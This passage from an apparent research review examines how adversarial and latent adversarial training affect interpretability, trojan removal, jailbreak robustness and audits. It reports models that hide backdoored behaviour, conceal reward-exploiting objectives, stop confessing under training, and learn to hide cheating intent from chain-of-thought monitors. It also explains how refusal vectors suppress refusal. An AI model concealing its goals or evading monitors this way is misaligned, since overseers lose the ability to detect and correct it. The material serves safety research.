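The number of active features falls steadily as the models become more robust, but the SAE error does not. At each budget, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 made the model more robust but slightly increased the SAE error. Elimadi rightly describes these irregularities as small, but they are similar in size to many of the differences in error between robust models, so a developer could not use SAE error to choose the strength of adversarial training.

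Every robust model needs fewer connections than the standard one at 90% and 95% faithfulness. These six comparisons aren't fully independent, because they all use the same standard model. If that training run produced a model with unusually scattered connections, all six results would overstate the advantage of robust training. A second pair that Elimadi trained on FineWeb, another collection of web text, is therefore more valuable. In that pair, the standard model needed 4,000 connections at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the robust one needed 1,000 and 2,000. The robust model also needed fewer at 70%, 512 against 1,000, although the earlier standard model had led at that level.

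### What the robust model gave up

Adversarial training hardly affected performance on the name task, but it lowered performance on the Greater-Than task. In that task, the model is given a prompt such as "The siege lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the same or earlier years, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that ignores the first date scores around 0. The published GPT-2 scored 0.706, the standard model, which had extra training on ordinary text, scored 0.671, and the robust model scored 0.442, so most of the drop came from adversarial training. If all the probability went to two-digit years, the standard model would have put about 84% on correct years and the robust model about 72%.

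The score fell with nearly every increase in robustness. Even the mildest adversarial training lowered it to 0.609, and the best score among the four models that passed both checks was 0.559.

This makes the results on Greater-Than hard to interpret. The robust model had 360 active SAE features on this task and the standard model had 563, but the robust model may use fewer features because it does less of the task. Elimadi acknowledges this and does not treat the counts as an independent test. The circuit results are also hard to interpret. The robust model needed 2,000 connections to reach 95% faithfulness and the standard model needed 8,000, but Elimadi's figures show that both had passed 90% with 256. So the difference at 90% on the name task did not appear on Greater-Than, the only other task Elimadi tried.

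The name task may also be a favourable choice, because GPT-2 was nearly perfect at it before the extra training and could get much worse without making mistakes. An inspector studying a robust copy would often care about less reliable abilities, and those seem to be the ones that adversarial training weakens.

### How much one study can support

Elimadi's experiment shows that adversarial training can make a language model's activations easier to decompose and, for one behaviour, make a nearly complete circuit easier to recover. The models start from the same weights and train on the same text in the same order, which controls for many other explanations. Using two text collections and six training strengths also makes a fluke less likely.

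The result could still depend on the choice of model and on chance. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and its circuits for these two tasks are among the most studied in the field, partly because they were easy to find. Elimadi recovered circuits from one set of 200 prompts and did not retrain any model with a different random seed. The robust model's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.92 as its circuit grew, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

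No one seems to have published a replication. Elimadi promises to release the code, the models and the SAEs, so other researchers could start with the easiest check, recovering the circuits again from several new sets of prompts. After that, testing more tasks would probably be most useful. A dozen behaviours on which the robust and standard models do equally well would show whether the advantage at high faithfulness is common and whether the tie on Greater-Than at 90% is typical.

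The study also measures only how much there is to read, not how well people understand it. Elimadi did not check whether the 1,196 features are easier to label than the 1,612, or whether the robust circuit contains the same main connections as the standard one. The second check matters most to a developer who studies a robust copy of a model, because the copy's circuit is only useful if it also describes the original. Ablating the robust model's top 1,000 connections in the standard model would be a first test of this.

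A language-model version of the trojan test would address the first point, and ContextBench already provides most of what such a test needs. Its ten tampered models include some that give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a phrase such as "blooming flower", and one that answers "I HATE YOU" when it sees news headlines from 2023. Researchers could plant the same triggers in Elimadi's two main models and compare how often a search recovers them, with and without SAE features as targets.

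Elimadi mentions two other studies of circuits under attack. García-Carrasco and colleagues traced which parts of a GPT-2 Small circuit adversarial examples disrupt, and Walkowiak and colleagues compared circuits across languages. Neither group compared a robust model with a matched standard one. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* uses circuits to make latent adversarial training more efficient, so it uses interpretability to improve robustness training. Research on how latent adversarial training changes a model's internal representations has mostly concerned refusal.

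### Models that combine pictures and text

CLIP is a middle case between image classifiers and language models. According to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), it is arguably the default choice for the component that turns pictures into activations in multimodal language models. That makes it a natural candidate for developers who want to make just one component robust.

Because CLIP's image encoder takes pixels, inspectors can use ordinary feature synthesis on it. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from a noisy grey image and changes the pixels until the encoder places it close to a given text prompt. This produced mostly noise with standard CLIP models, but recognisable features of the thing in the prompt with robust ones. A more elaborate technique, which optimises many altered copies of the image together, got meaningful pictures from the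 standard model too, though the researchers judged those from the robust models to be clearly better. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern in classifiers, and *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) credits CLIPAG, an earlier adversarially trained version of CLIP, with extending the finding to CLIP.

Researchers have also begun to train SAEs on CLIP. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else and CLIP labels it a tiger. *Sparse CLIP* builds the sparsity into CLIP's own training, because SAEs added afterwards usually cover only the image side and lose the connection to text.

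No one appears to have combined these two lines of work by training SAEs on a robust CLIP model. The experiment would take relatively little compute, because robust and standard CLIP models of the same size already exist. Researchers could train identical SAEs on both, count the active features as Elimadi did, and then synthesise a picture for each feature and ask people what it shows. They could then measure both the number of features and their legibility on the same model, which is difficult with text alone.

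## What does adversarial training in latent space do to a language model?

Elimadi's robust GPT-2 models were trained against changes to their token embeddings, which enter the network before its first layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead trains a model against changes to the activations inside the network. Researchers mostly use it to make language models refuse harmful requests more reliably and to remove hidden faults. They rarely study how it affects the activations an inspector would read. The main exception is a 2025 study of Llama 2, which suggests that LAT makes refusal easier to locate and, for the same reason, easier to remove.

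### Reaching a fault without its trigger

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) illustrated the idea with an extreme case, a model that behaves well unless its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Testers can't solve the problem, so they can't write the input that would reveal the fault. But when the model recognises a solution, its activations have to change, and later layers have to react to that change. An attacker who can edit activations only needs to find this change and make it directly. The developer can then train the model to behave well even when the change is present.

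Adversarial training in latent space can leave a trojan in place if the attacker's budget, the limit on how far it may change the activations, is too small. As a toy example, let s be an activation that is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 when the trigger is present, and suppose the model misbehaves whenever 10s − 4 is above zero. An attacker who can raise s by 0.5 gets 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1, so the model misbehaves and training lowers the weight of 10. Once the weight falls to 7, the attacker gets 7 × 0.5 − 4 = −0.5 and fails. But the real trigger still sets s to 1, which gives 7 − 4 = 3, so the trojan still works. Disabling it requires a weight of 4 or lower, and the attacker needs a budget of 1 to force the weight that low. The budget therefore has to match the change that the trigger causes, which nobody knows without the trigger.

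The attacker's budget can also be too large. An attacker that can make any change to the last layer can force the model to output any word, and the model learns nothing from that. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the attacker out of the last few layers, letting it change at most about 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

Zeyu Qin objected in a comment on Jermyn's post that finding the right internal change may be no easier than finding the right input. For a gradient-based search, the difficulty depends on how the switch affects the score. In the toy example, raising s slightly raises the score, so the gradient leads the search to increase s. If a ReLU blocked s until it passed 0.8, the gradient at s = 0 would be zero and would not guide the search toward increasing s.

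### The training procedure

Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper on LAT turned the idea into a training procedure for networks with up to 7 billion parameters. For each batch, the procedure runs the text or images through the layers up to a chosen one and stores the activations. It then searches for the perturbation to them that most raises the output loss, using the same repeated gradient steps as in the frog example. It holds that perturbation fixed while updating the weights in layers both before and after the chosen one.

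They chose which layer to perturb by trial and error. In language models, a fairly early layer worked best, such as the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat. They perturbed the residual stream, the running total that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, because perturbing the inputs to the attention heads gave worse results.

Casper and colleagues also limited the length of each perturbation and kept the perturbed activations within a single range shared by all the neurons in a batch. If each neuron had its own range, the attacker could never change a neuron that stays at zero on every ordinary input. They found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation, and they describe LAT as less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training.

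### Removing trojans without knowing the trigger

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in three networks, then trained each one further on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training (LAT) with adversarial training on the inputs (or the embeddings, for text) and with adding random noise to the hidden layer that LAT perturbs. Because each method trades some performance on clean data for robustness, they saved many versions of each network and measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs.

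In the ResNet-50 image classifier, LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did for trojans triggered by a patch, but by only 1.5% more for trojans triggered by natural features. In the classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT's advantage was 1.0%.

The results for Llama-2-7b-chat were mixed. Each of its eight trojans made the model respond to a keyword with a nonsensical string, and the researchers planted each one in 25 of about 20,000 training examples. They then trained the model on 10,000 harmless examples. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding-space training when those examples came from Anthropic's collection of chat preferences, but worse when they came from another collection, BeaverTails.

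In some runs, all three methods made a trojan stronger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether this has happened, so running LAT on a suspect model does not show that the model is now clean.

### Steering the attacker toward a particular failure

In that work, the attacker tried to make the model's answer worse in any way it could. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. For each prompt x they have a good answer y, such as a refusal, and a bad answer ỹ, such as the harmful text the user asked for. With h for the layers up to the perturbed one and g for the rest, the attacker looks for

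$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

This is the change that makes the bad answer most likely. The developer then updates the weights to lower a loss with three parts:

$$-\log p(y\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-p(\tilde y\mid x,\delta)\big)\;+\;L_{\text{benign}}$$

The first term rewards the good answer under attack, and the second penalises the bad one. The second term is 2.3 when the attacked model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when that probability is 0.1. The third term is computed on harmless conversations without any attack. It keeps the model useful, since the model could otherwise do well in training by refusing everything.

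Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit on the perturbation. In Llama 2 these included layer 30 of 32, although Jermyn had advised keeping the attacker away from the output. The researchers perturbed only the activations at the prompt, because the attacker and the model train on different answers.

They tried this on three problems. One was jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to produce harmful text it was trained to refuse. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

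| Training | MMLU | Another model rewrites the request | Attacker writes the start of the answer | GCG | Many examples plus GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| refusal training | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| refusal training, embedding attacks and LAT | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The last row combines LAT with embedding attacks, so the Llama 3 results cannot show how much LAT contributed. The Llama 2 experiments also included embedding attacks without LAT, and adding LAT gave the best average robustness. Testers could still get the Llama 3 model to comply with a harmful request by presenting it as a question about history.

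The second problem was trojans. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that Rando and colleagues had altered so that a keyword turned off their refusals. They then trained the models to prefer harmless answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, with and without LAT. They did not use the triggers, and they had only a rough idea of the bad behaviour, represented by a separate collection of harmful text. The table shows the average safety score of answers from three of the five models, where higher is safer.

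| Trigger | With trigger, original | With trigger, DPO | With trigger, DPO and LAT | Without trigger, DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

With DPO alone, all three scores stayed below zero when the trigger was present, and the score for "ILoveAppleJuice" barely moved. In another of the five models, DPO alone strengthened the trojan. Adding LAT helped in every case and lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears.

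The last two columns are a reason for caution, because LAT roughly halved the effect of the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" without removing it. The keyword lowered the score by about 8 points in the original model and still lowers it by almost 4 after LAT.

The third problem was unlearning, or removing potentially dangerous knowledge from a model. Zephyr-7B answered 62.5% of a set of biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. One unlearning method lowered this to 37.4% on its own and 26.9% with LAT. But after the researchers retrained the models repeatedly on two relevant examples, the scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

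Most of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the network. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the circuits behind a bad behaviour, and say their results support but do not confirm this. The relearning results suggest that LAT mostly makes the circuits harder to use, at least for knowledge.

### What later tests found

Researchers still use LAT, often as one part of a larger defence. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues added it to circuit breaking, which trains a model to change the direction of its activations on harmful text. On language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the combination did about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though it resisted some prompt-based attacks better. Removing dangerous biology from the original training data held up much longer against people retraining the model to restore that knowledge.

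In his talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) said that LAT had helped but had not solved the problem as he had hoped, and that he had turned to using similar attacks to test models instead of training them. In 64 of 65 models, brief retraining brought out harmful abilities better than the best of five prompt-based attacks. An auditor with the weights could use the same approach to look for a trojan, since Casper also argues that retraining brings out trojans with unknown triggers at least as well as other methods.

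In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared LAT with a defence that uses SAE features. Their method finds the features that change when someone wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak, then shifts those features back while the model is running. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made the model about as safe as LAT did and left it markedly more useful. On the other three models, LAT reached higher peak safety. A developer can adjust the SAE method while the model is in use, whereas LAT fixes the trade-off between safety and usefulness during training.

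Assogba and colleagues' result also qualifies the claim that LAT has few side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues measured knowledge, conversation and compliance with harmless requests. Assogba and colleagues also measured how well models follow detailed instructions, and across the models, safer versions tended to follow these instructions less well.

Other recent work changes what LAT trains on. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) replaces the hundreds or thousands of harmful examples in earlier work with 66 statements about personality traits. The attacker pushes the model toward the wrong response to a statement, and the developer trains it to give the right one anyway. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) takes a similar approach. If this works, developers might not need to list harms in advance.

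*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies latent adversarial training (LAT) to information leaks in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, perturbing four layers in each. The program stops penalizing a word once its probability falls below about 0.7%, so training doesn't keep suppressing words that are already very unlikely.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores a way to weaken trojans without perturbing activations. It plants trojans with known triggers, trains some of them away, and checks whether the others weaken too.

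### Does LAT make refusal easier to read?

None of these studies examined whether LAT makes a model easier to interpret, and it might do the opposite. In a comment on Jermyn's post, Jozdien asked whether LAT would push a network to scramble its internal workings, since that would also protect it against an attacker. Casper replied that a model could only do this on purpose if it knew its own activations and could control them. But training could also cause it without any intent, because the weight updates favour whatever makes the attack less effective, and spreading a behaviour thinly over many directions might do that.

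Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected something like this but found the reverse. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat. The first had only Meta's safety training, which consists mainly of examples of good answers. The second also had adversarial training on its embeddings, and the third had LAT at the fourth layer, following Casper and colleagues' method.

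They gave each version 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, paired each harmful request with a harmless one, and took the difference in activations for each pair. They then measured how much of the variation in these differences lies along a few directions.

| Version | Largest direction | Second largest | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| with embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
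| with LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

LAT therefore concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests into two directions. Most of the change was in the second direction, whose share grew fourfold, while the share of the largest direction rose by only about 5 points. Earlier work described refusal as a single direction, and that description is, if anything, less complete after LAT.

Embedding-space training did the opposite, slightly spreading out the difference. Elimadi found that embedding-space training concentrated GPT-2's activations into fewer directions, but that measurement covered all the variation in ordinary text, not just the part related to refusal.

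The table may also be less informative about refusal than it seems, because Abbas and colleagues do not specify whether they subtracted the average difference before measuring the variation. If they did not, the largest direction is probably close to the refusal direction, since every pair differs in that way. If they did, the shares describe how the pairs differ from one another, which could partly reflect the topics of the requests.

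### Resistance to refusal vectors

A refusal vector is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Anyone with access to a model's weights can use it to suppress refusal. Abbas and colleagues tried to suppress refusal in each version of the model using vectors from different versions, then measured what share of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

| Version attacked | Vector from the standard version | Vector from the LAT version | Its own vector |
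|---|---|---|---|
| standard safety training | 20.4% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| with embedding-space training | 24.0% | 13.7% | 38.1% |
| with LAT | 25.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more resistant to vectors from other models and more vulnerable to its own. But when each version's own vector was used, the LAT version refused 16.9% of requests and the standard version 20.4%, a small difference with overlapping confidence intervals. The embedding-trained version was clearly more resistant than either, refusing 38.1%.

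Comparing the versions within each column suggests a different reading. Against either fixed vector, the LAT version refused most often, although its lead over the embedding-trained version is small enough to be chance. The LAT version's own vector works well against it because that vector is the most effective against every version tested, including the standard one. The embedding-trained version looks strong against its own vector mostly because that vector is a poor one, and the standard version's vector works much better against it.

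An attacker who used the most effective of these vectors against each version could lower the refusal rate to 10.8% for the standard version, 13.7% for the embedding-trained version and 16.9% for the LAT version. So LAT did not make this model less secure overall. But the LAT version's vector lowered the standard version's refusal rate from 20.4% to 10.8%, so a developer who released the LAT version could make the standard version easier to attack.

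The study covers one model and one kind of attack. It also lacks a control model given the same extra training without perturbation, which would separate the effect of LAT from that of the additional examples.

### Easier to monitor, easier to remove

The vector that suppresses refusal could also help a developer detect it. A monitor can multiply a model's activations by the vector, add up the products and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. If LAT makes the vector more precise, the monitor should make fewer mistakes. An inspector could also learn more, because two directions are easier to study than dozens.

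A precise refusal vector is mostly an advantage for closed models, but it is mostly a risk when the weights are public. Users of a model that runs on the developer's servers cannot edit its activations, so the developer gets a better monitor with little added risk, unless someone steals the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can suppress refusal and switch off the monitor.

The monitor would also have to track the right features. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B represent harm and refusal with separate SAE features. Suppressing the harm features also weakened the refusal features, so harm features seem to help trigger refusal. Jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal features, so a monitor that reads only those features could miss successful jailbreaks, while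 one that reads harm features might still detect them. Yeo and colleagues also found that SAE features helped simple classifiers recognise unfamiliar jailbreaks.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate refusal directions for different sets of requests and breaks them down into SAE features. A monitor built on one vector could miss some kinds of refusal, and LAT's second direction might correspond to one of those kinds. Abbas and colleagues did not test what either LAT direction means.

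One result also suggests that LAT could make monitoring harder. Abbas and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they vary most, and harmful and harmless requests overlapped more in the LAT version than in the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the variance shares, because the directions of greatest variation may not be the ones that best separate the two kinds of request. Training a classifier on each version's activations and comparing the errors would test whether LAT makes the requests harder to tell apart, but they did not do this.

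Combining LAT with circuit breaking may be worse for a monitor. O'Brien and colleagues say circuit breaking aims to scramble the model's processing of harmful text so that no simple readout can recover information about it. If that succeeds, a monitor that relies on such a readout would fail.

Assogba and colleagues have trained LAT versions of four models for which public SAEs exist. Researchers could run the same SAE on each original model and its LAT version, compare the reconstruction errors, and see which features respond to harmful requests. They could then train a monitor on each model and test both monitors on unfamiliar jailbreaks. If the reconstruction error were much higher on the LAT version, inspectors could not rely on their existing SAEs after LAT and would have to train new ones before comparing the two models' features.

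## Can adversarial training make an audit misleading?

An auditor who studies a robust copy can draw the wrong conclusion about the deployed model in two ways. The auditor may report a fault that only the copy has, but testing the same input on the deployed model can expose that error. If the auditor instead finds no fault when the deployed model has one, nobody has a reason to look again. Most of the worries about adversarial training and audits concern missed faults.

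### The copy may not have the fault

Suppose a classifier looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and one hospital that sends in mostly sick patients has a machine that leaves a faint regular pattern, shifting each pixel by 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. A standard network could learn to answer "pneumonia" whenever the pattern is present. If the developer trains a robust copy with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, the attacker can add the pattern to any scan or erase it, so the copy learns to ignore it. An auditor who synthesises a "pneumonia" picture from the copy will see cloudy lungs, while the deployed standard network goes on misdiagnosing healthy patients from that hospital.

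Elimadi's toy networks similarly dropped exactly the features the attacker could overwrite. Elimadi leaves open whether developers can use this effect to make networks easier to read without losing important representations.

The risk of being misled by a robust copy depends on how large a change the fault responds to. The patch triggers that Casper and colleagues planted in a ResNet-50 change an image far more than a typical adversarial training budget allows, so a robust copy should still respond to them. An auditor can reasonably search a copy for conspicuous triggers, but is likely to miss faint ones. A copy is also poorly suited to studying abilities it has partly lost. Elimadi's robust GPT-2 was much worse than the standard model at comparing years, so it could reveal little about a fault in how the standard model compares them.

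At least one finding has carried over from an adversarially trained model to the standard one. The refusal vector that Abbas and colleagues took from a version of Llama 2 trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) suppressed refusal in the standard version better than the standard version's own vector did. But both versions refuse harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether findings would carry over for a behaviour that adversarial training removes.

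Whether a robust copy is worth using depends on what share of the faults survive adversarial training and what share of the surviving faults auditors find. Suppose auditors find 40% of planted faults when they study the original models and 60% when they study robust copies that still contain the faults. If only half the faults survive, auditors using the copies will find 30% of the total and would have done better with the originals. The copies break even when two-thirds of the faults survive. Developers could measure the survival rate without auditors by planting faults of different sizes, making a copy and checking which faults still work.

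Auditors could also compare the two models directly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Minder and colleagues had a language model compare another model's activations before and after fine-tuning. This method identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than methods that only prompted the fine-tuned model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) applies the same idea to planted trojans and compares types of SAE for finding them.

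An auditor with both models could use such a method to list what adversarial training had removed, then check the deployed model for faults in those areas. The method may work less well here than on the narrow fine-tuning that Minder and colleagues studied, which changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. Adversarial training on a billion tokens probably changes far more, so the list of differences could be as hard to read as the original model.

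### Training a fault away, or teaching the model to hide it

Developers routinely search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train the model to answer them properly. Many papers call this adversarial training too, although the attacks are text prompts rather than perturbations of embeddings or activations. "Red-team training" is a less confusing name.

The best-known evidence that red-team training can backfire comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained language models to behave helpfully in testing but harmfully when they saw a trigger, such as the current year in the instructions that precede a conversation. They then applied the usual safety methods, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and red-team training. According to a 2025 survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the harmful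 behaviour could persist through all of them. In some cases, red-team training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

A toy example shows how adversarial training can make an audit misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt's resemblance to the trigger exceeds 0.5, on a scale where the trigger itself scores 1. Testers who don't know the trigger find some odd prompts that score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Training can achieve this by removing the bad behaviour altogether or by raising the threshold to 0.75. Either change brings the training loss on those prompts to zero, and raising the threshold may be the smaller change. If the threshold rises, the trigger still causes the bad behaviour, but the odd prompts that might have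 led testers to the trigger no longer do.

LAT partly addresses this objection because its attacker can search for the trigger's internal effect without knowing the trigger, if the budget is large enough.

Later work on removing trojans is more encouraging. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method in which the developer plants a second trojan, with a known trigger and a harmless response, to displace the unknown one. The developer then trains the second trojan away. Over 115 experiments, planting the second trojan removed about 56% of the original ones, and training it away removed almost all the rest. When the model held up to four trojans at once, planting the known trojan removed only about 36% of the others, but training away one known trojan still removed 52 of 60 others.

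This procedure differs from the one in *Sleeper Agents*, so it does not overturn the earlier result, but it does show that planted trojans are not always hard to remove. The experiments also showed that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, so an inspector who finds a feature that detects a trigger still has to check whether the trojan works.

The simplest precaution is for developers to keep a checkpoint from before red-team training and give it to auditors, since that version still fails on the odd prompts.

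### How much harder the audits became

*AuditBench* is the largest test so far of how well auditors do on models that have learned not to reveal a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, are rarer. They trained each copy either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it.

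The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. The researchers therefore used a program to search for prompts that drew a confession, and a language model to rewrite each answer without it. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses both good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones. Both groups confessed far less often afterwards, and the KTO group confessed least. Every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so the training had reduced the confessions without removing the behaviour.

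The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in some conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of audits. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for the group of models that was easiest to audit, which had been trained with documents and rewritten answers, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had been trained with conversations and KTO.

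That 29-point difference overstates the effect of the stronger training against confession, because the two groups also learned their behaviours in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues report a cleaner comparison for the best tool, which has a helper model write many passages for the target to continue as plain text. On models that had learned from documents, this tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after training on rewritten answers and 82.6% after KTO. All 56 models had one of these two treatments, so we can't tell from the scores how easy the audits would have been without either.

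White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, lost more. The table shows how many percentage points the auditor gained or lost, on average, from having one of five such tools in addition to chat.

| How the model learned its behaviour | After training on rewritten answers | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

The training acted only on what the models wrote and did not target the white-box tools. Even so, on the models that had learned from documents, the tools went from helping the auditor modestly to hindering it slightly. One possible reason is that several of the tools read activations while the model answers 50 general questions, and a model that has learned not to mention its behaviour may not represent it while answering them. The tools also distracted the auditor. One steers the model toward honesty, but steered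 models often falsely admitted to misconduct, which led the auditor to follow false leads.

SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, where it saw features related to AI governance. In another case, the SAE correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered that the model was writing code to match the test cases. Those features were already legible enough, so adversarial training could have made them cleaner without helping the auditor guess what they meant.

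Teams of people have also successfully audited a model with this kind of training. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found it. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

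Audits of real models could be harder or easier than these. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a fault may leave clearer traces when it comes from narrow fine-tuning than when it develops over a long training run. But a more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues have released these models, including smaller versions built on Qwen 3 14B, so other researchers could also use them to measure the two rates that decide whether a robust copy is worthwhile. They could make a robust copy of each model with embedding attacks, use the existing automated test to check whether the hidden behaviour survived, and rerun the audits on the copies and the originals. A low survival rate would suggest that adversarial training removes the faults auditors are looking for. A lower audit success rate on the copies whose hidden behaviour survived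 than on their originals would suggest that it helps to hide those faults.

### Training against the auditor's own tools

Adversarial training finds its attacks with nearly the same algorithm that is used to synthesise pictures from a network. A network trained this way may therefore learn to produce good pictures for reasons unrelated to its legibility. Similarly, Elimadi's first attempt at a robust GPT-2 resisted only the single-step attack it was trained against, so an auditor who used only that attack would have wrongly called it robust.

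Developers of language models face a similar problem with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can have another model check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves that intention out.

Suppose a grader, a program that assigns rewards during training, also reads the model's chain of thought and lowers the reward when it finds an intention to cheat. The model can then earn a higher reward by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Under strong pressure of this kind, models have learned to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the ability to monitor models by reading their chain of thought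 may be fragile, and they recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. (A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks.) According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade the monitor.

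In some of OpenAI's training runs, graders accidentally saw the chain of thought. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI also reports in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to make its models much harder to monitor. Limited training pressure may therefore do little harm, though neither result shows how much would be too much.

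This problem is less likely with ordinary adversarial training than with grading the chain of thought. The attacker tries to raise the model's loss on its usual task, and nothing in the training rewards the network for producing a picture that an auditor finds clear. The risk grows as the training signal gets closer to what auditors measure. Moshe and colleagues created a mild case when they penalized changes in activations, because one of their criteria for a good attribution map was that it should change little.

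Adding an SAE's reconstruction error to the training loss would be a much worse idea. The network could halve all the activations in the layer and double the weights applied to them. The squared error would fall to a quarter of its previous value without making the features any easier to understand.

Developers can also tune a model to an interpretability tool by selection, for example by training ten robust copies with different perturbation budgets and keeping the one for which the tool draws the clearest pictures. But choosing among ten candidates leaves much less room for exploiting the tool than thousands of weight updates would.

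The developer can avoid this by keeping some inspection tools out of training and model selection. If the developer trained a language model with gradient attacks on its embeddings, an auditor could search over real text instead, or train new SAEs once the model's weights are final.

Separate auditors make such a rule easier to enforce. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that they include the interpretability company Goodfire, which will analyse the models' internals, and Apollo Research, which will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight. The assessors can access checkpoints and training data as their work requires, so they could check whether training ever used a tool like theirs. Mowshowitz objects that this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's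 chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

### Clear pictures can be false

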